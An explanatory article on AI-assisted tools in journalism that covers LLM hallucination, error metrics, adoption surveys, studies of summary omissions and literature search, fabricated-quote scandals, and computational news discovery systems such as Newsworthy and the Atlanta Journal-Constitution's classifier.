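# AI-assisted tools in journalism: finding story angles, studying news diversity, and the checks both need

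## What AI-assisted tools do in a newsroom

AI-assisted tools in journalism help reporters and editors find, read and judge material for the news. They transcribe recordings, search and summarise large sets of documents, suggest story angles, and count who is quoted in news stories. Newsrooms had software for parts of this work well before chatbots existed, but most new tools since 2022 have run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce or label text in reply to an instruction. According to Charlie Beckett, who heads the JournalismAI project at the London School of Economics, newsrooms currently use AI mainly to assist journalists with jobs like transcription, filtering email and testing headlines (Worsfold, 2026, in *Journalism and AI*).

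### Following a story through the newsroom

Suppose a town council renews a school-cleaning contract with a company that failed several inspections the year before. Before a newsroom can publish an article about the vote, someone has to notice the lead, read the material, choose an angle, do the reporting, verify the findings, write the story and edit it. People often move back and forth between these steps, but they are distinct jobs, and AI-assisted tools help much more with some than with others.

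A lead is a sign that something may be worth reporting. It might be one sentence in a three-hour council meeting that no reporter attended. The Philadelphia Inquirer built a tool called Scribe that transcribes videos of public meetings, so that reporters can follow many municipalities and school districts at once. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) describes Scribe and a New York Times tool that monitors and summarises podcasts from the "manosphere", a loose network of online shows aimed at men. The journalist gets a transcript or a digest with an odd detail in it. An editor still has to judge whether that detail is newsworthy, meaning whether it has enough impact, novelty or conflict to report.

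The reporter then has to read the contract, the inspection reports, and perhaps a very large release of council emails. Tools can search this material, summarise it, or pull names, dates and sums into a table. The New York Times has a tool called Cheatsheet for datasets too large for anyone to read. Output is most useful when it includes the source passage, meaning the words in the original document that the tool's statement is based on. Without that passage, the reporter has to search the documents again to check anything.

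A story's angle is the question it addresses or the perspective it takes on its subject. The same contract could lead to a story about council spending, children in dirty classrooms, or how inspections work. At Tagesspiegel, a Berlin daily, an editor submits a story idea to an AI assistant, which checks it against the paper's target reader, its goals and a model of what readers need. The assistant returns suggestions and questions, which the editor can use to adjust the angle, framing and tone, or ignore.

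Tools help least with the reporting itself, the phone calls and visits. A reporter still has to get the cleaning company's reply to the allegations. Tools can propose interview questions and transcribe the answers, but transcription raises the problem of where the recording goes. Wilson notes in *Covering the Planet with the Tools That Tax It* that the Danish outlet Zetland built its own transcription tool because the existing ones were not private enough.

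A tool can point to what needs checking, but verification means using evidence outside the tool to establish that a statement is true before publication. Worsfold recounts how the freelance journalist Rob Waugh grew suspicious of "Barbara Santini", a psychotherapist whom publications had quoted hundreds of times and who answered questions on almost anything within seconds. Waugh ran the quotes through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and concluded that they were AI-generated. But Pangram makes mistakes, and a real therapist could also use a chatbot. Stronger evidence came from attempts to find Santini, which turned up no office, website or way to book an appointment.

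An LLM can write a draft or a headline, correct a paragraph, or shorten a finished article. Beckett sees adapting stories into shorter, audio or translated forms as one of the biggest opportunities.

### How a language model works, and why it makes things up

Software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A large language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous collection of text. Further training makes it good at following instructions. When a reporter pastes in an inspection report and asks for a summary, the report becomes part of the input, and each word of the summary depends on the report and on patterns learned in training.

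That basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the report. The likely sentence is usually also the right one, because the report is in the input. Problems start where the report omits a detail or is ambiguous. If cleaning contracts typically run for three years and this one has no stated term, the summary may still include "a three-year contract" because the phrase is very plausible. A hallucination is a statement by an LLM that its material does not support, and it reads as smoothly as the correct sentences around it.

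Wilson's training handout for environmental journalists cites a November 2025 Deakin University study in which GPT-4o invented 19.9% of the academic citations in reviews of mental-health research. Many of the invented citations carried identifiers that led to real but unrelated papers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rate is a poor guide to current models. The kind of error is more informative. The citations were correctly formatted but their content was wrong, as one would expect from a program that generates plausible text.

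Older tools have different weaknesses. Keyword search returns the documents that contain a given word. It cannot invent a passage, but a search for "failed inspection" misses the email that reads "they got marked down again". A statistical classifier learns which words go with which label from a few hundred documents that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant, then scores new documents. It can mislabel a document, but it cannot make up a date. Its main drawback is that every new question needs a new set of labelled examples.

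An LLM takes the question in plain English, often needs no labelled examples, and can recognise the email about being marked down. It can also answer in its own words, which allows it to hallucinate. A reporter can limit this freedom by asking only for a yes or no and an exact quotation. The LLM then behaves more like a classifier, and the reporter can check the quotation by searching for it.

### Counting the errors

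Testing how well a tool picks relevant documents requires a golden set, which is a sample that people have already labelled as relevant or not. Suppose a council releases 100,000 emails. Two reporters carefully read a random 1,000 and mark the 50 that matter to the story. They then run the tool on the same 1,000 emails, and it flags 80, of which 40 matter.

| | Matters | Does not matter |
|---|---|---|
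| Tool flags it | 40 | 40 |
| Tool passes over it | 10 | 910 |

Precision is the share of the flagged items that were right: 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of the right items that the tool flagged: 40 of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 + 0.80) ≈ 0.62, or 62%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a tool can't get a high F1 score by flagging everything. A tool that flagged all 1,000 emails would have perfect recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average would be 52.5%, but F1 would be under 10%.

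Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is close to useless here. The tool classified 950 of 1,000 emails correctly, or 95%, but a tool that flagged nothing would also score 95%, because 950 of the emails do not matter.

Reporters lose time on the 40 false alarms because they have to open each email to see that it is irrelevant. The 10 missed emails could make them miss the story, and nobody will notice, because nobody opens emails the tool didn't flag. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a tool with 80% precision and 50% recall would also score 62%, even though it would miss 25 of the 50 relevant emails. For a reporter looking for the one damning message, recall usually matters more, until there are too many false alarms to read. The golden set has only 50 relevant emails, so each one changes recall by two percentage points, and small differences between tools mean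 little.

### Reading help, drafting and direct publication

A newsroom can use AI in three ways, and people often don't specify which they mean. A tool may help a journalist read and judge, as in most of the steps above. It may draft text that an editor then revises; Pew Research Center cites Cleveland's Plain Dealer, which uses AI to draft articles. Or it may write text that goes straight to the public.

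Chatbots on news sites are the clearest case of AI output being published directly. Staff can test the system, but they can't realistically approve each answer before a reader sees it. The fact-checking organisation Factchequeado runs one called Chat Migrante for Spanish speakers in the United States, which draws on selected official information and Factchequeado's own journalism. According to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Factchequeado arranged regular automated tests with the vendor and runs its own evaluations every two weeks.

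The reporter is usually the first person to meet an error in reading help, while the editor is the first to meet one in a draft and the reader the first to meet one in directly published text. Reading help is often safer than the other two uses, but it can still affect editorial judgement. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 works from journalism studies and computing, argues that this judgement drifts towards LLMs through everyday workflow, without any policy calling for it. For example, a reporter who reads only a summary relies on the tool's selection of what is important, even if none of the tool's words appear in print. The review bases its argument on other people's findings and does not measure how often this drift happens.

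### How many journalists use AI

The most widely circulated figure for 2026 comes from the media-software company Muck Rack, which found that 82% of the journalists it surveyed use at least one AI tool on a list. MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off* reports that 897 journalists, most of them in the US, answered between January 30 and March 2. Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* quotes the Muck Rack report as finding that 18% "use none of the listed tools", down from 23% a year earlier. The 82% therefore includes journalists who use a tool only for the occasional transcript as well as those who use one all day.

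In Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 21% of respondents said they did not use generative AI, a share similar to Muck Rack's. Cision, a public relations company, surveyed 1,899 people in 19 markets in January and February. The two surveys agree less than this suggests, because more than a third of Cision's North American respondents were non-users, about twice the share in Muck Rack's mostly American sample from nearly the same weeks. The two companies asked different questions of different mailing lists, and Cision's list includes influencers and bloggers. Only 11% of Cision's respondents in Asia-Pacific were non-users, compared with 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Unless Cision weighted its results, the overall figure of 21% implies that roughly half the answers came from Asia-Pacific.

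Cision's breakdown by task is more informative:

- 48% had used generative AI in the past year to brainstorm angles, interview questions or headlines.
- 43% had used it for research or fact-checking.
- 41% had used it to transcribe or summarise interviews and audio.
- 27% had used it to create content.

Yet only 10% of the journalists named AI tools among the resources they most often rely on for story ideas or leads, while 66% named press releases and other PR material. It seems many journalists ask chatbots what to do with a lead, but few expect chatbots to supply leads.

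Lambertini and colleagues surveyed newsroom leaders instead of individual journalists. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting arm, and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, collected 448 responses, 377 of them complete, from 86 countries between March 19 and April 24, 2026. The organisers recruited by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, and 43% of respondents were in Europe, so this is not a random sample of the world's newsrooms. For transcription and translation, 78% had built AI into daily production, with AI assisting a person in 68% and doing the task on its own in 10%. For other tasks, the share using AI in daily production was usually between 21% and 40%, and AI worked alone in 4% of newsrooms or fewer. This does not contradict Cision's 48% for brainstorming, since a reporter using a private chatbot account does not count as an integrated newsroom workflow.

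In this survey, 34% of newsrooms had no dedicated AI lead at all, and another 23% had one at executive level, outside the newsroom. The Reuters Institute article combines the two groups when it reports that 57% of newsrooms "have no AI representation in their organisations", although the second group does have someone in charge of AI.

None of the three 2026 surveys can be used to estimate what share of all journalists use AI. A more representative sample is better for that, like the one in the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, whose 1,004 journalists broadly represent the UK profession. But its data are from August to November 2024, which is old for this subject.

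### Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian

*As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares three large organisations using policies, trial reports and other public documents, so its evidence is mostly what the organisations chose to publish about themselves.

Reuters, a commercial news agency, uses AI for speed. Its Lynx Insight tool analyses financial data and Fact Genie processes company press releases, and some financial alerts go out within six to eight seconds. Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) reports in *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* that the agency's earnings coverage grew by 400%. Reuters requires journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publishing them, but in a few seconds an editor can do little more than compare a figure with the press release. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think such a brief check may be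 tolerable in finance, where traders spot a wrong number at once, and riskier in political or investigative work, where an error can persist for years.

The publicly funded BBC mostly applies AI to text that journalists have already written. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) reported that the BBC announced the trials in June 2025, after 18 months of internal tests. "At a glance" summarises longer articles in bullet points, and Style Assist rewrites local stories in the BBC's house style. Jalalian Ebrahimi reports that rewriting time fell from 30 minutes to under five. A journalist must approve every result, which reduces the time saved. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call this a "verification tax".

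The Guardian, which belongs to a trust and relies heavily on reader contributions, was initially the most reluctant. Jalalian Ebrahimi's study describes it as rejecting generative tools, but in March 2026 it began to allow limited uses with a senior editor's permission, including transcription, suggested image descriptions and the analysis of parliamentary documents. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), which accompanied the change, still warns that generative AI is "not reliable or consistent".

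Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi attribute these differences to how each organisation earns its money and what it sees as its mission. This explanation fits the three cases, but three are too few to test it, and the Guardian changed its rules while its ownership stayed the same.

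## How accurately the tools read: summaries, extraction and literature searches

A tool reads a document faithfully if its output adds nothing to the document, leaves out nothing that matters, and does not change what people said or did. Suppose the minutes of the school-cleaning vote contain this passage:

> The council voted 5–2 to renew the contract for two years, provided that the company passes an inspection in March. Councillor Reed said she believed the company had falsified its cleaning logs.

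A summary could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The council renewed the £400,000 contract." | The minutes give no price. |
| Omission | "The council voted 5–2 to renew the contract for two years." | The inspection is missing. |
| Alteration | "The company falsified its cleaning logs." | One councillor's belief has become a fact. |

The invention and the alteration are both hallucinations, because the minutes support neither sentence. The omission doesn't count as one, because everything in that summary is true. A tool could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero and still leave out the inspection, which is probably the best lead in the passage. How much an omission matters also depends on the reader. The invented price is wrong for everyone, but the inspection matters more to an education reporter than to someone tallying council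 votes.

### Summaries of council meetings

Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches journalism at New York University, described two tests of AI tools in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism" (2025). In one, her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York.

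The team gave each chatbot six prompts, three for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500. In the simplest, the team just asked for a summary. In others, it asked for plain language and key details, or listed questions such as who spoke and which items the council approved. The team ran every prompt five times, producing 120 summaries per meeting, and compared them with human-written summaries.

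For short summaries, every chatbot except Gemini beat the human writers. The machine summaries contained more facts and almost no hallucinations, and the simplest prompt got the highest accuracy ratings. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with less than 1% of its facts wrong or invented. The long machine summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations than the short ones. The chatbots took about a minute per summary, compared with three to four hours for people.

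The "half the facts" result is hard to interpret because Schellmann gives no figure for how much two human summaries of the same meeting overlap. A three-hour meeting contains far more facts than fit into 500 words, so two good reporters would also pick different ones. The chatbots' result would be respectable if human summaries typically shared 60% of their facts, but poor if they shared 90%. The test also used records from only three governments, and its models are now well over a year old. It is decent evidence that those chatbots mostly got facts right, but weaker evidence about how much they missed.

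### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reporter who doubts the £400,000 price can search the minutes for it, but nothing in the summary would prompt a search for an inspection it left out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no piece of output to check. The reliable way to find one is to read the original, which the summary was meant to spare the reporter from doing.

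Using a second LLM as a checker doesn't solve this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations, each with one clean note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered. They then had an LLM assess both notes against the transcript, using eight versions of the instructions and scoring. The LLM rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. These figures count ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

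The LLM did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6% of the clean ones. The eight basic versions ran without extended reasoning to keep costs low, so their results probably understate what a current model can do with more time.

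People may be less prone to overlooking omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. Those doctors presumably had a good idea of what belonged in the message, while a reporter who hasn't read a three-hour transcript is much less able to notice what a summary leaves out.

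Karkehabadi and colleagues tried another way to detect omissions. They changed one fact in the meeting transcript, for example from "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and measured whether a language model then gave the existing summary a lower probability. If the probability barely moves, the summary probably left that fact out. With four small models, the method scored a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Much of this came from sensitivity to wording, and correcting for that lowered the figure to about 60%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can't reveal an omitted fact that nobody knew about.

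Studies that compare summaries with the full record find many omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had flagged in LLM-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting those that at least one of them confirmed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who judged LLM answers about scholarly papers complained, without being prompted, about incomplete answers. Council minutes are simpler than hospital records, so these numbers won't apply to them, but summaries of minutes probably leave out important details too.

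### Why the same question gets different answers

Schellmann's team repeated each prompt because chatbots often answer the same question slightly differently. The program usually picks each token somewhat randomly from the likely ones, and an early difference affects everything after it. If one summary of the meeting opens with the budget and another with the schools, they will fill their 500 words with different things. Tools that search before answering add variation because they may retrieve different passages or web pages each time.

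Answers to narrow questions about a fixed text should vary less between runs than summaries, because a summary involves many more choices. In Fox and colleagues' study, the checkers reached the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeat runs.

Reporters can sometimes find omissions by comparing runs. If the inspection appears in only one of five summaries, the other four left it out. Agreement between runs is less informative, because the same model can easily make the same mistake five times.

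### Newer tests of summaries and document questions

The test closest to investigative document work is almost as old as Schellmann's. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the US fight over banning TikTok. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites passages in them. Overall, 30% of answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. These percentages are rough because they come from only 40 answers, all marked by one person.

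Most of the errors were misreadings of the documents rather than made-up names or numbers. The tools presented a senator's opinion as fact, like the summary that dropped Councillor Reed's name, or confidently described a document's intended audience when the text gave no hint of it. An opinion presented as fact is easy to miss because the claim does appear in the documents. A reporter who checks only names, dates and sums won't catch either kind of error.

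Some newsrooms can't send confidential files to an outside company. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models that run on a newsroom's own computers and found high citation accuracy but uneven reliability.

The best newer evidence on meetings comes from Cisco, which makes the Webex conferencing software. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 114 meetings, including 34 city council meetings. GPT-5.1 scored 0.942 out of 1 for coverage and 0.886 for completeness. These scores are far better than "half the facts", but the two results are not directly comparable because LLMs drafted the reference facts in this test and automated judges did the scoring.

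Accuracy looked much worse. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, had the best average score, 0.583. The newest of the three models kept more of the meeting, but there was no sign that it was more accurate. The differences between the models were statistically significant for retention but not for accuracy.

People still summarize some other kinds of document better than AI models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The texts ranged from news and EU law to Chinese fiction. Readers who weren't told who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The readers found human summaries more informative and faithful, but thought GPT's and Claude's were more coherent.

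This seems to conflict with Schellmann's result for short summaries. The documents and human writers differed so much between the two studies that it's hard to say why. Liu and colleagues suggest that fluent prose can make a summary seem more complete than it is, which is a reason for caution about overall ratings. They describe alterations, such as changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order, as common and hard to detect.

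All of these tests gave the tools documents to read. The widely quoted 45% error rate for AI assistants, reported in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, comes from a study in which public broadcasters asked chatbots general questions about the news. It is weak evidence of how well a tool summarises a file a reporter uploads.

### Exact quotations

The best tools can now copy a source passage almost perfectly. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools had to record how each article used the term and supply a supporting quotation, which a script then checked against the article. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, copied all 100 of its quotations word for word, and Claude Code, running Claude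 Opus 5, copied all 101 of its quotations word for word. NotebookLM changed the wording in 7 of its 101.

The tools were much worse at judging how important a passage was to the article as a whole. All three found the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in any depth, so recall was 100%. But of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing, Claude Code labelled 40% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%, which reduced precision to between 21% and 35%. A tool that made this mistake with council minutes would accurately quote a councillor's one remark about the cleaning company, then report that the meeting had discussed the company at length.

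A tool can also attribute a real quotation to the wrong source. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM for a written overview of the literature, it took a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript and attributed it to a published study. A search for the sentence would have confirmed that it existed, so a checker would have had to open the cited article to see that it wasn't there. Mistakes like this would also distort a count of whom the news quotes.

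An exact quotation also doesn't prove the claim next to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and back each claim with a verbatim quote. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quote for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge rated only 37.1% as fully supported, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. When a claim wasn't fully supported, the quote usually backed part of it but left out a detail.

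When the team searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. The model had often made a claim that the guidelines supported but quoted too little of the text to show it. The quotation can help a reporter find the right page, but the reporter still needs to read the text around it.

### Searching the scientific literature

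Schellmann's other test was about science reporting. A reporter who gets a press release about a "groundbreaking" study needs to know what other researchers have found. Her team gave four award-winning papers, from social science, computer science, chemistry and medicine, to Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus, and asked each tool for related work. The team compared each tool's list with the 31 to 79 works cited in the paper's own literature review.

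Most tools found under 6% of those works, which is at most four papers even for the longest review, and often they found none. Semantic Scholar had the only good result, a match of about 50%. The tools' results also barely agreed with one another, and most tools gave different lists when the team tried again a few days later.

Researchers' citations may be an imperfect standard for judging literature search tools, because researchers don't cite everything relevant and cite some papers for other reasons. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had an LLM rate the citations in 250 computer science papers. It rated only 51% as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the top results from the best automated rankings. The researchers' citations were also 2.5 times as likely as results from those rankings to be to their own work or that of direct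 collaborators. The LLM saw only the title and abstract of each cited work, so it probably underrated citations to standard methods and software. Still, Schellmann's test gave the tools no credit for relevant papers that the authors hadn't cited, which could explain some of the low scores but not why the tools gave different answers a few days apart.

Newer tools do better, but not by enough to rely on. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, on the topics of 72 expert surveys of LLM research. The best of the original seven agents found 20.92% of the papers the experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25.14%. Sahu and colleagues built a system that follows references from paper to paper. It found over 80% of the cited works, but only in lists of about 10,000 candidates. In the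 top 100 results, the best version found 22% of the cited works, and 8% of the results were correct.

Al Kalbani and colleagues set the clearer task of finding every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume". They checked the results against the same set of 102 articles. Codex found 42, ChatGPT's research mode 40, Gemini's 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. When the team signed in to a university library and reran the two coding agents, Codex found 82 and Claude Code 79.

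The main obstacle was access, as the agents ran into paywalls, sites that block automated visitors, and old articles that exist online only as scanned images. Between them, the five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A freelance science reporter without a library login can expect results closer to the lower figures, with a bias towards recent work.

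Every article the tools named in these five searches was real. By contrast, GPT-4o often invented citations in the Deakin University study. The tasks were different, but a tool that searches a live index can take titles from it, so it should be much less likely to invent them.

### Relying on a summary for background

Schellmann recommends using long AI summaries only for background research, perhaps when a reporter has no time to read the full transcript, and never for publication. But background notes can end up in the story, and the reporter may not have checked them first.

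Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, held a fellowship at the publisher Mediahuis. He summarised reports with AI tools and said he "worked from those summaries, trusting they were accurate". CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of the 53 posts on his Substack newsletter contained fabricated quotes. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Mediahuis suspended him. Vandermeersch said he should have presented the quotes as paraphrases, but CJR's writer, one of the people he misquoted, could find no original statement that he might have been paraphrasing.

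A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake in February 2026. In a statement reproduced by Aftermath, he said he had been ill and had pasted a blog post into ChatGPT to find out why another AI tool had refused to process it. His notes ended up containing a paraphrase of the blogger's words, which he published as a direct quotation. Ars Technica then fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In both cases, comparing the quotes with the originals would have exposed the problem.

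That kind of check doesn't catch omissions. If the summary leaves out the March inspection, the reporter won't write about it, and the fact-checker will have nothing to question. If the reporter decides from the summary that the meeting was dull, there will be no draft to check. Using summaries for background reading can therefore do harm when it determines what gets reported.

How much harm an incomplete summary does depends on what the reporter would have done otherwise. If nobody was going to read the transcript, even a summary with half the facts is a clear gain. If the summary replaces three hours of reading by someone who has covered the schools for years, the newsroom may miss stories. The tests so far count facts and errors in summaries, not missed stories, so they can't show how often this happens.

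Extraction is probably better than a summary for documents that could decide whether there is a story. A reporter could request every vote, condition, contract and named company, each with its source passage. Listing facts in a similar way helped Fox and colleagues' checkers find omissions, and the tool doesn't have to fit a three-hour meeting into 500 words. Judging by the Spanish plume test, the list will include many passing mentions. The reporter will have more to read, but should be less likely to miss the inspection.

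## Finding leads in documents and data

An extraction tool can list every vote and contract from a council meeting, but someone first has to decide that the meeting is worth examining. Reporters never look at most meetings, court filings and agency reports, because there are too many. Newsrooms have therefore tried software that scans the records in bulk and picks out the few items that may be worth a reporter's time.

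The software only picks out leads. In the school-cleaning story, a lead might be a line in the minutes recording that the council renewed the contract of a company with failed inspections. It becomes a finding once the reporter has read the inspection reports, heard the company's reply and established that the failures were real. She can choose her angle, such as council spending or dirty classrooms, before or after that work.

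A tip from a person can also be a lead. A cleaner who calls to say that the logs are false can answer questions and describe things that no document records, though she may have a grudge. A reporter can't question a line in a spreadsheet but can usually open the record behind it.

Researchers call this use of software computational news discovery. In *Computational News Discovery*, Diakopoulos (2020) defines it as using algorithms to direct editors' attention to possible news before publication. He interviewed 18 people who had built or used such systems and concluded that turning the systems' leads into publishable stories still took a lot of human effort.

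### Stand-ins for newsworthiness

Datasets don't include a measure of newsworthiness. A record number of burglaries may be big news in one town but old news in another, where the local paper reported it last week. CJR's *An algorithmic nose for news* (2018) lists some of what editors weigh, including the publication's focus, its audience, and what else is in the news. Most of these factors aren't in the data, so programmers measure something else and hope it correlates with what editors care about.

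| What editors look for | What software can measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Distance from the average | A typing error in the data is also far from the average |
| Impact | Number of people in the area | A harm may fall on very few of them |
| Change | Rise or fall since last year | Small numbers jump around by chance |
| Fit with the outlet | Likeness to its past stories | Subjects it has always ignored score low |

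The Washington Post used the first three in Lead Locator, a tool that suggested US counties where political reporters might go to meet voters before the 2020 election. Diakopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Location-Based News Leads for National Politics Reporting*, describe how it turned novelty into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a county and the average:

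z = (county's figure − average) / standard deviation

If average turnout in a state is 55%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a county with 62% turnout has a z-score of 1.75. The tool combined these scores with each county's population and political relevance, such as how far its vote had shifted since 2012, and ranked the counties by the weighted total.

The tool typically wrote a bullet point about a measure when a county was more than one standard deviation from the average. This is a low threshold, because about a third of counties in a bell-shaped distribution are that far from the average. Some of the voter data also came from a vendor's undisclosed statistical models, so Diakopoulos and colleagues considered the data suitable only for generating hypotheses.

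The fourth measure comes from *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023). The researchers linked San Francisco policy documents and meetings to articles in the San Francisco Chronicle, then trained a system to predict which policy items the newspaper would cover. When expert journalists judged the items themselves, the system's picks reached an F1 score of 68%. That score is decent, but the system learned from what one newspaper had chosen to print. If the Chronicle had neglected a neighbourhood for years, that neighbourhood's problems would appear in the training data as not newsworthy.

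### Anomalies in public statistics

Newsworthy, a Swedish service, grew out of a project called Marple. In its first months, Marple found a wave of bicycle thefts in Gothenburg and a record number of reported drug offences in Sollefteå, a small municipality in the north, as Finnäs (2016), in *Journalism++ Stockholm gets Google funding to develop automated news service*, reported. The method works roughly like this:

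1. A program collects public figures on subjects such as crime, property prices and unemployment, and splits them by municipality.
2. A statistical model looks for outliers, trends and other departures from what is normal.
3. The program compares the local figure with the national trend, so that a reporter can see whether the change is really local.
4. Templates turn the result into a few sentences and a chart, with a link to the data.
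5. Journalists who subscribe to that dataset get an alert.

The second step is the hard one. Suppose a municipality averages four bicycle thefts a month. If thefts happen independently of one another, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one month out of 20. Sweden has 290 municipalities, so if they were all like this one, about 15 of them would have at least twice their average number of thefts in a typical month. Each would get an alert with correct figures, even though the underlying rate of theft hadn't changed.

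If a model flags a small place only after a bigger jump in thefts, its precision rises, but it is slower to flag a real theft wave there, which lowers recall. Journalism++'s *Newsworthy* (2017) says the service uses Bayesian models, which combine prior expectations with new figures and can make this kind of allowance. These models still can't distinguish a crime wave from a change in how the police record thefts, so a reporter has to call the police to find out.

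Those calls take time. During its pilot, Newsworthy sent 30 to 100 leads per dataset per month across its network of test users. Staffan Mälstam of Radio Sweden told CJR that one solid lead a month might be fine, because one or two people needed a week to turn a lead into a proper news package. A similar American system sent fact-checkers 15 claims a day from CNN transcripts, and The Washington Post got about one extra fact-check a month out of it, or one for every several hundred alerts.

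Such alerts can be useful despite their low yield. One led the Post's fact-checker Glenn Kessler to start looking into a murky claim about Palestinian payments weeks before Israel's prime minister made a similar one in a speech. But because the yield is low, a newsroom short of reporters gains little from more leads.

Newsworthy had trouble supporting itself through news. *Data Journalism as a Service* (Appelgren and Lindén, 2020) follows the company and its sister firm until 2019 and describes how the founders had to find customers for their journalistic methods outside journalism, at least for a time. Newsworthy also kept its media customers, and Uppsala University's *Data-driven journalism for the future* (2023) describes it selling news items and ideas to local papers, including a breakdown of carbon emissions by municipality.

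### Narrowing 100,000 documents

Anomaly detection works on numbers, but many public records are written in prose. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had this problem when it reported on Georgia's medical board. Its reporter Danny Robbins was working on stories about prison medical care when he noticed that the board let doctors keep practising after it found that they had sexually violated patients. He compiled about 70 cases, and in roughly two-thirds of them the doctor kept the licence or got it back.

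To find out whether Georgia was unusual, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked regulators in every state for data on disciplined doctors. Nearly all replied that they kept none, according to the newspaper's account of the project. Its data team then wrote about 50 programs to copy board orders from regulators' websites, and collected more than 100,000 documents, which would have taken years to read.

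So the team trained a classifier. Reporters labelled the files of a couple of hundred doctors as sexual misconduct or not, and a logistic regression learned how strongly each keyword pointed one way or the other. It adds up the weights of the words in a case and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose, using invented weights, that every case starts at −3, "chaperone" adds 2.5, "boundary" adds 1.5 and "unprofessional" adds 0.5. An order containing both "chaperone" and "boundary" totals 1, which gives a probability of 73%. An order that calls the same offence only "unprofessional conduct" totals −2.5, or 8%, so it goes to the bottom of the pile.

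The team read every document in the more than 6,000 cases that remained. A case can contain several documents, so the common summary "100,000 documents down to 6,000" confuses cases with documents. Online Journalism Awards puts the reading at 10,000 documents, which means the classifier cut the team's reading by about 90%. The investigation identified more than 3,100 doctors whom boards had sanctioned since 1999 after accusations of sexual misconduct. The project still relied heavily on people, and CJR (2016) counted 44 who had a role in it.

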